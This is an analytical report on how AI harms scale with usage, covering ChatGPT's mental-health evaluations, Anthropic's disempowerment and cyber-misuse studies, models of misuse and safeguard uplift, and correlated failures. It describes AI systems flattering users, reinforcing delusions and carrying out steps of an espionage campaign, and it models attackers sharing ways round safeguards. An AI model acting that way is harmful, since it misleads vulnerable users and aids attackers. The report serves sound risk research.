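OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model, GPT-5, on October 3, 2025, and compared it with the August version. It tested both on more than 1,000 difficult conversations for each problem and used automated graders to score the responses. It also estimated how much less often the new version responded poorly in real traffic. Separately, clinicians compared the new version with GPT-4o, an older model.

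| Problem | Desired responses in August | Desired responses in October | Fall in poor responses, real traffic | Fall in poor responses against GPT-4o, judged by clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar | 27% | 92% | 65% | 39% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 77% | 91% | 65% | 52% |
| Emotional reliance | 50% | 97% | about 80% | 42% |

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) explains that the company built its new tests around cases that its existing models handled badly. The August score of 27% therefore doesn't mean that ChatGPT failed three out of four users with psychosis. Choosing those cases lowers the old model's score and tends to exaggerate the improvement. OpenAI also used the same written guides to train the model and to track its performance, so the graders were checking for what the model had learned to do.

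The clinicians' ratings provide a partial check, and they show a smaller improvement. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* had reported that the August GPT-5 already gave over 25% fewer poor responses in mental health emergencies than GPT-4o. A further 65% reduction in the October model would bring the total reduction to about 74%, but the clinicians found a 39% reduction for psychosis and mania. They were judging especially hard conversations, which may explain the gap. The automated graders may also have been more lenient.

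More than 170 clinicians contributed to the work, and psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed over 1,800 responses. They agreed on whether a response was desirable 71% to 77% of the time. Two reviewers who each approved half of the responses at random would agree 50% of the time, so this is roughly halfway between chance and perfect agreement. With that much disagreement, clinicians can establish that one model is clearly better than another, but they can't reliably measure a failure rate of a few per cent.

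Long conversations are a particular concern, since Brooks's delusions built up over nearly a month. OpenAI estimated that its latest models were over 95% reliable in a set of long, difficult conversations, but did not say whether this meant each reply or a whole conversation. If each reply had an independent 5% chance of being poor, a conversation with 100 replies would almost certainly contain at least one poor reply.

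Independent tests also found a large improvement. Transluce, a non-profit that studies AI behaviour, published results in August 2026 from over 50,000 simulated conversations between 77 versions of AI models and invented users in crisis. The newest models reinforced delusions or mania in 2% to 36% of the conversations, depending on the model, compared with 69% to 82% for GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5. The newest models almost never encouraged suicide, though some would still help write a farewell note. Many of the invented users were designed to be difficult cases, so these percentages are far above the rates ordinary users would encounter. Transluce could test the older models only through the interface for developers, and they may have behaved differently in the apps most people used.

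### How much growth a better model can offset

The number of people in distress who get a poor response in a given week is

users × share in distress × chance of a poor response

OpenAI published how much the rate of poor responses fell in real traffic, but not the rate itself. If, for illustration, one in ten users with explicit signs of suicidal intent got a poor response from the August model, that would be 120,000 people a week at 800 million users. A 65% fall would reduce that to 42,000, and growth to 1.2 billion users would then raise it to 63,000.

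The invented 10% affects these head counts but not the comparison between them. If the poor-response rate falls by a fraction *r*, the number of users can grow by a factor of 1/(1 − *r*) before the weekly total returns to its old level. The next table applies this formula to the smallest and largest falls the clinicians found, and to OpenAI's two estimates for real traffic.

| Fall in the poor-response rate | Growth in users that would cancel it | Weekly total at 1.2 billion users, compared with the old model at 800 million |
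|---|---|---|
| 39% | 1.6 times | about 9% lower |
| 52% | 2.1 times | 28% lower |
| 65% | 2.9 times | about 48% lower |
| 80% | 5 times | 70% lower |

Even the smallest of these improvements more than offsets ChatGPT's growth from October 2025 to September 2026, if the share of users in distress stayed the same. In the first row, a rise in that share from 0.15% to just over 0.16% would cancel the remaining gain. With a 65% fall, the share would have to nearly double to cancel it.

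Continued user growth can outweigh a one-time drop in the poor-response rate. To offset ChatGPT's eightfold growth between 2023 and October 2025, the rate would have had to fall by 87.5%. To offset growth from a million users to a billion, it would have to fall by 99.9%. The rate may also rise when a flawed update reaches every user at once.

Fewer poor responses may not mean proportionately less harm. If an update removes many slightly clumsy replies but does not prevent the rare delusions that last a month, the number of poor responses will fall much faster than the harm to users.

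### Comparison with the general population

The shares look small beside surveys of mental illness. The National Alliance on Mental Illness, a US advocacy group cited by Platformer, reports that nearly a quarter of Americans experience a mental illness each year and that 12.6% of those aged 18 to 25 had serious thoughts of suicide in 2024. OpenAI's 0.15% is about one-eightieth of that 12.6%.

Most of that gap may come from what the two figures count. The survey covers a year, and OpenAI's estimate covers a week. If each of those young adults had serious thoughts of suicide in only one week of the year, about 0.24% would have them in a given week. Many must have had them for longer, which raises the weekly figure. But many would never mention them to a chatbot, and serious thoughts are more common than explicit plans. Young Americans are also a small part of ChatGPT's users. The comparison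 therefore can't show whether ChatGPT users are more or less distressed than other people.

Mental health professionals told the New York Times that OpenAI's psychosis figure, 0.07% of users, might understate the risk, because studies suggest that 5% to 15% of people are prone to delusional thinking. That is about 70 to 200 times OpenAI's figure. Both estimates could be right, because the higher one covers people who might be vulnerable to a chatbot that agrees with everything, while OpenAI's covers users who show signs of an emergency in a given week.

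### Why the shares may change as a service grows

Suicidal thoughts are common among young adults, so the share of users in distress could rise if a service gains young users faster than older ones. OpenAI published its first report on teenagers in October 2026. They spent an average of under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT, and fewer than 2% used it for more than three hours without a break, according to Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026). The danger is probably greatest among the heaviest users, so the low average is not very reassuring. Two percent of 10 million teenage users would be 200,000 people.

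Growth in new countries can change both the true share of users in crisis and the measured share. Raicu noted in *About Chatbot Psychosis* that by May 2025 ChatGPT was growing over four times as fast in the poorest countries as in the richest. People in poorer countries may have less access to mental health care and so rely more on a chatbot. They may also describe distress in ways that OpenAI's system recognises less well. OpenAI consulted clinicians who had practised in 60 countries, but it did not break down its estimates by country or language.

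The measured share may also rise because people write to ChatGPT more the longer they use it. If each message carries the same small chance of revealing suicidal intent, someone who writes 50% more after six months is nearly 50% more likely to reveal it in a given week, even if they feel no worse. Long use may, however, help to cause emotional attachment. In March 2025, a study by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) had troubling findings about heavy users, according to the New York Times article excerpted in MIT Media Lab's *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. Safety researchers suggested reminders to take a break, but some colleagues thought the study was too small and not rigorous enough, and the idea stalled for months.

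### Disempowerment in Claude conversations

The best public evidence of a trend comes from conversations with Anthropic's Claude. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for conversations that could disempower users, meaning lead them to false beliefs, value judgments that aren't their own, or actions that conflict with their values. This category is broader than mental illness, but it includes cases in which Claude confirmed a user's belief that spies or relatives were persecuting them.

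The researchers analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations from one week in December 2025. One Claude model removed those with little relevance, such as purely technical work, and another rated the rest from "none" to "severe". Unlike OpenAI's estimates, the results include a measure of each of the three quantities.

| What the conversation showed | Share of conversations | Number per 100 million conversations |
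|---|---|---|
| A severely vulnerable user, for example in acute crisis | about 0.3% | about 300,000 |
| Severe potential to distort the user's view of reality | 0.076% | 76,000 |
| Signs that the user had adopted a distorted belief | 0.048% | 48,000 |
| Signs that the user had taken an action against their own values | 0.018% | 18,000 |

The first row measures distress, the second measures poor responses, and the last two come closer to measuring harm. Even these don't prove that Claude was the cause, because the researchers couldn't know what the users would have believed or done without it. But the researchers could detect only what users revealed within a single conversation. They would usually miss someone who sent a message Claude had written and regretted it a week later, so Sharma and colleagues think the last two figures are probably underestimates.

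The ratings were also imprecise. Over 95% came within one level of a human's rating on a four-level scale, but a one-level difference could mean "severe" where a person would have chosen "moderate". The initial filter discarded just over a tenth of the conversations that the researchers wanted to keep.

About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for disempowerment, compared with under 1% of those on software development, which made up about 40% of all conversations. These problems should therefore grow more slowly than total conversations if Claude's new users are mainly programmers, and faster if they mainly seek personal advice.

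Sharma and colleagues studied change over time in more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment rose over the period, with a sharp increase around June 2025, though it stayed below 10%. Sensitive topics became more common, but the rate also rose within those topics, so the shift in topics can't explain the whole increase.

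If the same thing happened in all Claude conversations, total harm would have grown faster than use. But people who rate conversations are not typical users, and as models make fewer simple mistakes, people may send fewer ratings about them, leaving a larger share about personal matters. Users may also have become more willing to confide in Claude. The rise coincided with the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 but took several months, whereas a new model alone would more likely have caused a sudden jump. The researchers could not separate these explanations.

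The problem might not correct itself, because users gave a thumbs up more often than average to conversations with potential for disempowerment, including those in which they seemed to have adopted a false belief. A company that trained its models to win such ratings could make disempowering responses more common. But in a test on 360 invented prompts, selecting the responses that Anthropic's own training signal scored highest did not make disempowering responses much more or less common.

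### The demand for regular figures

The shares of users showing signs of distress that OpenAI published in October 2025 appear to be its latest. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), published in February, described new safeguards but gave no new shares. OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) presented a test of how models handle a wider range of mental health conversations. The test can measure whether models' responses improve, but not how many users are in distress.

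Adler has argued that OpenAI should publish its mental health data over time, because a single estimate can't show whether a problem is growing or shrinking. Platformer likewise hoped for updated data within six months to a year. Adler also warned, as Raicu noted, that companies are more inclined to publish results that reflect well on them. The October figures fit that pattern, since OpenAI released them with news of a 65% to 80% improvement. Tech Policy Press' *We need to know more about how AI is affecting mental health* attributes much of the knowledge gap to deliberate secrecy by the companies. A World Health Organization workshop called for tracking long-term outcomes such as emotional dependence, according to SmarterArticles' *A Million Crisis Chats Weekly* (2026).

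Outside tests can reveal problems that company figures leave out. In the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, testers discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new teenage accounts linked to a parent's account, and no parent received an alert. OpenAI replied that alerts can take hours to start working after accounts are linked, partly because of the scale of its service, and that most of the tests had probably ended by then. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI首份青少年报告* (2026), the testers answered that some accounts had been linked long enough for alerts to work. So few accounts can't establish how often alerts fail across the service, but OpenAI could publish that rate.

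OpenAI argues more broadly that distress exists in every society, so a larger user base will inevitably include more people in distress. The company has added tests for psychosis, mania and emotional reliance to the standard checks it runs before each release. It cautions that future measurements may not be comparable with past ones because its methods keep changing.

That caution is reasonable, but OpenAI could still publish a useful trend. Whenever it changes its method, it could apply the old and new versions to the same month's conversations and use the difference to adjust the earlier figures. This would not require keeping conversations for years, which privacy rules may prevent. Sharma and colleagues had to rely on rated conversations for their trend because Anthropic deletes unrated ones sooner.

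## Deliberate misuse and the number of attackers

Any large user base includes people in crisis, but criminals and spies choose their tools, and for some kinds of attack, only a few dozen people in the world may have both the skill and the desire to carry them out. If a chatbot's user base grows a thousandfold, so could its number of attackers, but that number could also grow by far less, or by more.

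### Attackers, attempts, success and damage

The expected harm from deliberate misuse is the product of four numbers:

expected harm per year = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) estimates these numbers for nine kinds of cyberattack, from amateur phishing (messages that trick people into giving away money or passwords) to espionage by states. The example it sets out in full is ransomware, in which criminals copy a company's data, lock its files and demand payment. The example assumes that groups of about ten people attack firms with 75 to 250 employees and get no real help from AI.

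Their best estimates are 10 such groups, 200 attempts per group per year, a 6.4% chance that an attempt succeeds, and about $0.8 million in damage when it does. That comes to 128 successful attacks and a little over $100 million in damage a year.

The group must succeed at nine steps, such as getting into the network and spreading through it, and the 6.4% comes from multiplying the estimated chances of success at each one. Those estimates range from 50% to 90%. Because the chances are multiplied, small improvements compound. If AI raised each step's chance by a tenth, so that 50% became 55%, the overall chance would rise from 6.4% to about 15%.

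The number of groups is the least certain of the four. Murray and colleagues assumed there were about 700 ransomware affiliates, criminals who rent their software from a larger gang. They then narrowed these down by group size, target and method to about ten, with a plausible range of 1 to 40. The estimate does not depend on how many people use chatbots.

Murray and colleagues asked nine cybersecurity experts how each number would change if attackers had unrestricted use of a model that could solve certain hacking puzzles. Because experts' time is scarce, they used a Claude model to simulate five specialists for the other eight kinds of attack. With the best models of October 2025, expected harm rose in seven of the nine cases. It fell in the other two, which they attribute partly to the simulated experts giving narrower ranges than those in the baseline. When human and simulated experts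 judged the same attack, the humans expected much larger increases, sometimes more than ten times as large.

Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions, and they left out any response by defenders, but their breakdown is still useful. No single factor of the four drove the increase in all nine cases. Attempts per attacker was never the largest contributor, because the simulated experts thought police attention and a lack of infrastructure would limit attackers.

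The breakdown can also separate the effect of user growth from that of better models, which a fitted exponent combines. Suppose users and attackers both increase tenfold over two years, while better models double each attacker's chance of success. Harm then increases twentyfold, so it scales with users at an exponent of about 1.3. User growth accounts for 1 of that, and better models account for the other 0.3.

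### Risk with and without the assistant

Murray and colleagues assumed that safeguards never stop an attacker. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) includes safeguards in its model. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. This one concerns an imaginary company whose assistant could help a novice cause large-scale harm. The novice has little relevant experience and less than $30,000, and an attempt counts only if it takes more than two weeks.

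The uplift model compares the risk with and without the assistant, and uses time as its measure of difficulty:

1. Experts estimate how many attempts people make each year, how long they are willing to spend, how much damage a success does, and how likely success is after a given time without the assistant. Together these give the existing risk.
2. The experts then estimate the chance of success after the same time with an assistant that answers everything.
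3. A red team, which is a group paid to attack the safeguards, measures how long it takes to get harmful requests answered. The company adds the time that attackers would lose to account bans.
4. The model adds this delay to the attacker's schedule. Someone who could have reached a given chance of success in four weeks now needs four weeks plus the delay.
5. Subtracting the existing risk from the risk with the safeguarded assistant gives the uplift.

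In an example with invented numbers, people make 50 attempts a year and give up after ten weeks, and the safeguards take up six of those weeks.

| Situation | Weeks left for the attack itself | Chance of success | Expected successes per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 10 | 1% | 0.5 |
| Assistant without safeguards | 10 | 5% | 2.5 |
| Assistant with safeguards | 4 | 2% | 1 |

Without safeguards the assistant adds two successes a year, and with them it adds half a success. If attempts double, both figures double.

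This model does not include the number of users, but that number can affect two of its inputs. More users may mean more attempts, which Clymer and colleagues hold fixed. More users may also shorten the delay, because a large public will find weaknesses in the safeguards that a small red team missed. Clymer and colleagues expect this to happen after release, and point out that the people who find and share a weakness need not be attackers. They therefore want the red team to keep working for as long as the assistant is available, and to search for weaknesses that others have published or put up for sale.

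They call it a toy model with highly uncertain inputs and say some of its assumptions are false, though a company can choose values that err on the side of caution. One of those assumptions is that each attempt is independent of the others, which isn't true when attackers share methods.

### How the number of attackers may depend on users

If a fixed share of any user base is dishonest, the number of attackers grows in proportion to the number of users. If that share is one in 100,000, a service with a million users has 10 attackers and one with a billion has 10,000. Proportional growth seems plausible for crimes that take little skill or planning, such as faking a receipt, because the offenders are ordinary users who have thought of a dishonest use for a tool they already had.

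Skilled attackers are scarcer, and a popular service can run out of new ones. If 70 of the 700 ransomware affiliates already used a chatbot when it had a million users, at most 630 more could have joined by the time it had a billion. The number of attackers would have grown at most tenfold while the number of users grew a thousandfold, so attackers would scale with users by an exponent of at most one-third.

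Attackers could instead concentrate on whichever service is largest. If a service grew from 10% to 50% of all chatbot users and its share of attackers rose from 2% to 80%, it would have five times as many users and forty times as many attackers, an exponent of about 2.3. Attackers can't keep growing faster than users, because a service that already has nearly every attacker has few left to attract. If the attackers have only moved from other chatbots, the largest company's problem gets worse but the total amount of crime stays the same.

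Each of these could be true of different crimes, so a single exponent for "misuse" would average together crimes that scale differently.

### What happens when attackers share weaknesses

Harm can outpace the number of attackers if they learn from one another. Suppose each of *A* attackers has a 1-in-10,000 chance of finding a weakness in the safeguards during a month, and that everyone can use a weakness once anyone has found it. The chance that at least one attacker finds something is 1 − (1 − 0.0001)^*A*, and if that happens all *A* succeed. The expected number of successes is therefore

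*A* × [1 − (1 − 0.0001)^*A*]

The table compares this with a case where attackers don't share the weaknesses they find, and with one where the company fixes each weakness a day after someone finds it. The last column assumes that each attacker tries once, at a random time in a 30-day month, and that there is always another weakness to find.

| Attackers | Successes without sharing | Successes with sharing | Successes with sharing and a one-day fix |
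|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01 | 1 | 0.04 |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 95 | 3.4 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 6,300 | 330 |
| 100,000 | 10 | 100,000 | 28,000 |
| 1 million | 100 | 1 million | 960,000 |

When there are few attackers, ten times as many attackers means ten times the chance of a discovery and ten times as many people to exploit it, so successes rise nearly a hundredfold (an exponent close to 2). Beyond about 10,000 attackers, a discovery is almost certain, and successes rise in proportion to the number of attackers.

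These are averages of lopsided outcomes. With 100 attackers, the average of one success a month comes from 99 months in which nobody succeeds and one in which all 100 do.

A one-day fix cuts successes by a factor of about 20 to 30 in the first three rows. Growth follows the same pattern but levels off only when there are about thirty times as many attackers. With a million attackers, the fix hardly helps because they find new weaknesses faster than the company closes old ones.

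Sharing an attack becomes nearly useless only if the company fixes the flaw before the next attacker tries it. If 100 attackers are spread evenly over a month, the company has about seven hours. With 1,000 attackers it has about 43 minutes, and with 10,000 it has a little over four minutes.

Daily updates can stop some attacks if they are slow enough. The imaginary company in Clymer and colleagues' safety case updates its assistant and filters every 24 hours to address newly identified weaknesses. An attacker who needs months of help would have to keep finding new ways in, but one who needs a single answer would finish before the next update. For larger failures, the company allows itself a month to repair the safeguards or restrict access. In one simulation where the safeguards failed completely, the risk took three months to exceed the company's limit, so a month was fast enough. Clymer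 and colleagues leave open what to do about harms that take only days.

Work on a fix also starts late, because a company can't repair a weakness it hasn't noticed. A trick that thousands of people share is easier to spot than one that a small group keeps secret.

A growing user base can increase misuse even when it contains no new attackers, because ordinary users can do all the searching for weaknesses. Suppose there are only ever 100 attackers, but curious users look for weaknesses for fun and publish what they find, each with the same 1-in-10,000 chance of finding one. With 1,000 searchers, the attackers can expect about 10 successes. With 10,000 searchers they can expect about 63, and with 100,000, nearly 100.

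### Crime in larger cities

The best-known measurement of whether harm grows faster than a system's size comes from cities. Luís Bettencourt and colleagues reported in 2007 that serious crime in US cities rose with population to the power of about 1.16. A city ten times as large would have about 14 times as much crime, or 45% more per resident. If chatbot misuse followed the same curve, growth from a million users to a billion would increase total misuse about 3,000-fold and triple misuse per user.

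Estimates of exponents like these can depend heavily on the statistical model used. Leitão, Miotto and colleagues (2016), in *Is this scaling nonlinear?*, re-examined 15 sets of city data with five statistical models. They judged four to be linear, four super-linear and three sub-linear, and could not decide on the other four. The usual method fits a straight line to the logarithms of the data, which gives a village as much weight as a city of millions. It also assumes that cities of every size scatter around the line to the same degree. For cinema attendance in European cities, the usual method gave an exponent of 1.46, while a model that relaxed that assumption gave 1.00.

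None of the 15 datasets was about US crime, so this is a reason to doubt the 1.16 but doesn't refute it. *Evolution of urban scaling* (2018), a study of Brazilian municipalities, adds to the doubt by citing research in which the exponent changed with the definition of a city. Altmann (2020), in *Spatial interactions in urban scaling laws*, objects that such analyses treat each city as independent of its neighbours, which is plainly untrue of a New York suburb.

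Even if the crime figure is right, it transfers poorly to AI. A larger city brings more potential offenders into contact with more potential victims. But a fraudster who uses a chatbot to write letters doesn't need to meet its other users, and the victims may never have used it. The figure also compares different cities in the same period rather than following one city as it grows. Offenders may also learn from each other when misusing AI, but the sharing calculation is a more direct guide to that effect.

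### Malware and market share

For years, criminals wrote malicious software for Windows and mostly left Apple's Macs alone. In *When Malware Attacks (Anything but Windows)*, O'Donnell (2008, reasoning reproduced by MacSurfer) used game theory to predict when that would change. O'Donnell assumed that Windows users ran antivirus software that caught 80% of new malware, and that Mac users ran none. If Macs have a share *m* of the market, an attack on Windows can infect 0.2 × (1 − *m*) of all computers, and an attack on Macs can infect *m*. These are equal when *m* is one-sixth, so O'Donnell expected attackers to turn to Macs at a market share of about 16%.

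Mass attacks on Macs arrived in 2012, when Apple's share was only 11%, according to a Slashdot post by Sparrowvsrevolution, *Game Theory, Antivirus Improvements Explain Rise In Mac Malware*. O'Donnell suggested that Windows antivirus software might be better than the model assumed. A detection rate of 88% would give a threshold of 11%, matching Apple's share, but one match obtained by adjusting an input after the event is weak evidence for the theory.

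In this model, attacks stay near zero while a platform is small and jump once it becomes the better target, rather than following a power law. Scientific American's *Big Mac Attack* describes another reason for such a jump. Criminals could buy ready-made Windows malware for hundreds or thousands of dollars, but anyone who wanted to attack Macs had to build the tools first.

How well this carries over to AI depends on who the victim is. Every additional Windows user gave attackers another computer to infect, so a larger user base made Windows a more attractive target. The same holds for attacks on a chatbot's users, such as a malicious add-on for a popular agent. But a criminal who uses the chatbot as a tool gains nothing directly from its other users, and has more reason to care how capable it is and how much trouble its safeguards cause. Its popularity might still help the criminal a little,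 since a widely used model has more published advice about it and more software built around it.

### Bug hunters and bugs

The closest data on the search for weaknesses come from bug bounty programmes, in which companies pay outsiders who report security flaws. *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?* (Maillart, Zhao and colleagues, 2016) studied 35 public programmes on the website HackerOne. The number of bugs found rose with the number of researchers to the power of 1.10 (± 0.03), so a programme with ten times as many researchers found nearly 13 times as many bugs.

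The exponent may partly reflect differences between the companies. A large firm with a lot of software attracts more researchers and also has more bugs, so some of the extra discoveries could come from the amount of software rather than the number of researchers. The data also cover only rewards paid, so they probably omit people who searched and found nothing.

The exponent of 1.10 is close to 1, which supports the sharing calculation's assumption that discoveries rise in direct proportion to searchers. The calculation gets an exponent of 2 by also assuming that everyone exploits each discovery. Bug bounties can't test that second assumption, because the finder reports the flaw to a company that wants to fix it.

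Maillart and colleagues also found that each researcher could expect to find only a bounded number of bugs in any one programme, so a programme needed new people to keep finding more. Discoveries fell with time since launch to the power of −0.4, so a typical programme received about a fifth as many reports in its 52nd week as in its first. New programmes drew researchers away from existing ones. If people who probe AI models behave the same way, they will test a new model most heavily just after release and then move on to the next one, however many users the old model keeps.

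### 832 accounts banned for cyber misuse

The most detailed public evidence on attackers who use AI comes from Anthropic. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, analysed 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They matched each account's activity to a public catalogue of hacking techniques and gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, based on the attacker's intent and skill, how much the model could contribute, and the actual or potential damage.

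Most of these people wanted help preparing attacks. The most common use was malware development, in 560 accounts. Only 54 used Claude to move through a network they had already broken into. Their average risk score was 56, compared with 47 for the whole sample.

The share of accounts with a medium or higher risk score rose from 33.5% in the first six months to 56.1% in the second. Guru and colleagues conclude that attackers are becoming more numerous and more dangerous, but a change in shares can support only the claim that they are more dangerous. The share could have risen by the same amount even if the number of accounts in the sample had stayed the same or fallen.

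The sample also includes only accounts that Anthropic banned for this kind of activity and knew enough about to list their techniques, so it leaves out attackers who escaped notice. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the increase in risk. We therefore can't use the 832 accounts to estimate what share of Claude users are attackers, or to determine whether the number of attackers is growing faster than the number of users.

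Four-fifths of the attackers in the sample used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. If that holds more widely, the number of people who use agents is a better starting point for forecasting this kind of misuse than the number who chat with Claude.

Technical skill was a poor predictor of how dangerous an attacker was. Its correlation with the rest of the risk score was 0.28, so it accounted for only about 8% of the variation in that score. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) reports that the least skilled attackers used about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20. Claude may have supplied skills that the weaker attackers lacked. The sample may also leave out people whose attempts were too crude to produce much evidence.

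Anthropic published another set of cases in September 2026, covering scams, surveillance, weapons and biology as well as hacking. These too are only the cases that Anthropic detected. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* used the heading "Cheaper attacks, not new ones". Cheaper attacks could mean more attempts per attacker, but that factor was never the largest contributor in Murray and colleagues' estimates.

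### Why user numbers predict catastrophic misuse poorly

The group behind an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 was an extreme outlier among the 832 attackers, with the maximum score of 100. It had broken into government and critical infrastructure targets in several countries. Claude carried out most of the steps, while people made the main decisions. The group used 30 techniques, no more than many medium-risk attackers used. Guru and colleagues attribute its higher score to the software it had built around Claude, which let the model link one stage of an attack to the next without waiting for instructions.

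Groups like that are rare in any user base, and their number doesn't grow tenfold when a chatbot gains ten times as many students and office workers. If there are twenty such groups in the world and fifteen already use a service, further growth can add at most five. What those groups can achieve depends on the model's abilities and safeguards, both of which can change suddenly even if the number of users stays the same.

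Very large harms also distort the statistics. Suppose a service's misuse consists of 1,000 frauds a year costing $10,000 each, plus a 1% yearly chance of an attack that costs $10 billion. The frauds cost $10 million a year, and the attack has an expected cost of $100 million. If users and frauds rise tenfold while the same few people remain capable of the attack, expected harm goes from $110 million to $200 million, an exponent of about 0.26. But in almost every year the attack won't happen, and the company's records will show only frauds rising in proportion to users. Anyone who fitted an exponent to those records would get 1 and miss most of the risk.

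Murray and colleagues see this as a weakness in their estimates. Damage per attack probably has a fat tail, meaning rare disasters make up much of the average, and experts are bad at allowing for them when asked for a typical value and a range. They suggest modelling the extreme cases separately.

The strongest reason to expect user numbers to matter more in future is that AI may enlarge the small group of people capable of causing mass harm. Clymer and colleagues worry about novices, who are held back mainly by a lack of skill. If a model makes up for that lack, the number of attackers is limited by how many people want to cause such harm, and a service with a billion users will include more of them than one with a million. Even then, the jump in risk would come from the new model that made novices dangerous, and growth in users would determine how many of them had access to it.

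### Open-weight models and the uplift of a single service

Anybody can download an open-weight model and run it on their own computers. Its maker can't ban a user or fix a weakness in copies that people already have, and nobody knows how many people use the model.

Open-weight models change the baseline for measuring uplift. In the invented example, an attacker had a 1% chance of success without AI, 5% with an unprotected assistant and 2% with a safeguarded one. Suppose an open-weight model gives the attacker a 3% chance. A sensible attacker will choose it over the safeguarded service, which then adds nothing to the risk, compared with one percentage point when the alternative was no AI. An unprotected service would still add risk, but two points rather than four. The uplift from a service therefore depends on how much more it helps an attacker than the best model they could download.

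This reasoning is correct for a company deciding whether to release one more model, but if every company relies on it, they will overlook the risk their models create together. Suppose two open-weight models each give an attacker a 3% chance of success. Withdrawing only one wouldn't reduce the risk, because attackers could use the other, so each has an uplift of zero. But together they have tripled the risk. Murray and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing today's attackers with a world in which AI gave attackers no real help. That comparison captures the combined effect of all models, but it can't determine how much of that effect each company is responsible for.

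Open-weight models might also reduce harm by helping defenders, an argument that Clymer and colleagues mention but set aside. In their terms, better defences would lower each attack's chance of success or the damage it causes, whichever model the attacker used.

Attackers' freedom to switch models also limits what a large service can learn about misuse from its own records. If the service strengthens its safeguards while its user base doubles, some attackers will leave for a model they can run themselves. The misuse it records will then grow more slowly than its user base, even if total misuse has not slowed.

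## Failures that reach many users at once

Thousands of attackers can exploit one published weakness in the same week. Ordinary users share a model, so many of them can also hit the same fault at once. These correlated failures don't change the long-run average harm in the linear baseline, but they make the harm arrive in bursts.

### How correlation makes bad days worse

Suppose people use a model *N* times a day and each use fails with probability *p*. The correlation *r* between two uses is 0 if their failures are unrelated, and 1 if they always fail together. Each use contributes *p*(1 − *p*) to the variance of the day's total, and each of the *N*(*N* − 1) ordered pairs of uses adds *rp*(1 − *p*). Adding these up gives

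variance = *Np*(1 − *p*)[1 + (*N* − 1)*r*]

The standard deviation, which measures how far a typical day strays from the average, is the square root of the variance. The table compares independent failures with failures that have a correlation of one in a million. In both cases *p* is also one in a million.

| Uses per day | Expected failures | Standard deviation if independent | Standard deviation if *r* is one in a million |
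|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1 | 1 | 1.4 |
| 10 million | 10 | 3.2 | 10.5 |
| 100 million | 100 | 10 | 100 |
| 1 billion | 1,000 | 32 | 1,000 |

With a correlation this small, if one use fails, the chance that any other given use also fails is two in a million instead of one in a million. With a million uses a day, the company would barely notice the difference. With a billion, the standard deviation of the daily number of failures is about 30 times what it would be if failures were independent, because the number of pairs of uses grows with the square of the number of uses.

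Failures are usually correlated because the failure rate changes from day to day. For example, the last row of the table could result from about 900 failures on 99 days out of 100 and about 11,000 on the remaining day. If failures were independent, even 1,200 in one day would almost never happen.

Correlation also makes a large sample less informative than it looks. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) divide the sample size by the bracketed term in the formula to get the equivalent number of independent observations. A billion uses with a correlation of one in a million are equivalent to about a million independent ones, and further growth cannot raise that figure above a million. A company that wants to know its average failure rate therefore needs data from more days, because more data from a single day may only give a precise estimate of that day's rate.

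### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, on April 24 and 25, 2025. The new version flattered users and, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. Late on Sunday, April 27, the company changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. On Tuesday Altman wrote that all free users were back on the old version and that paying users would follow, as quoted in Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong*.

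Users therefore had the flattering model for three to five days. OpenAI reported 500 million weekly ChatGPT users in its first post on the episode, which Longterm Wiki reproduces. That is roughly the most people the update could have reached, since some of them didn't open the app on those days or used another model.

OpenAI gave no estimate of the harm, and the only evidence is examples. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* repeats a Bloomberg report of a person who pretended to have an eating disorder and asked ChatGPT for affirmations. ChatGPT responded with lines celebrating hunger. OpenAI later estimated that 0.07% of weekly users show signs of psychosis or mania. If that rate already held in April, about 350,000 of the 500 million weekly users showed such signs, but nobody knows how many of them the update made worse.

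OpenAI has explained why it missed the problem. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. The update did well in automated tests and in an A/B test, which compared the reactions of a small number of users who tried the new version with those of other users. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but none of the release tests measured flattery, and OpenAI released the update because the users in the trial liked it.

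A larger trial would probably not have helped, because people enjoy flattery and so the fault registered as a success in the trial. The rule of three applies to failures too rare to appear in a sample, but this fault was common enough for the public to notice within days.

Restoring the old version did not end the problem either. Allan Brooks's month of delusional conversations with ChatGPT began in May, after the rollback. The update had worsened an existing tendency for everyone at once, and the rollback undid that change, but the tendency itself remained.

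### Sexualised images made with Grok

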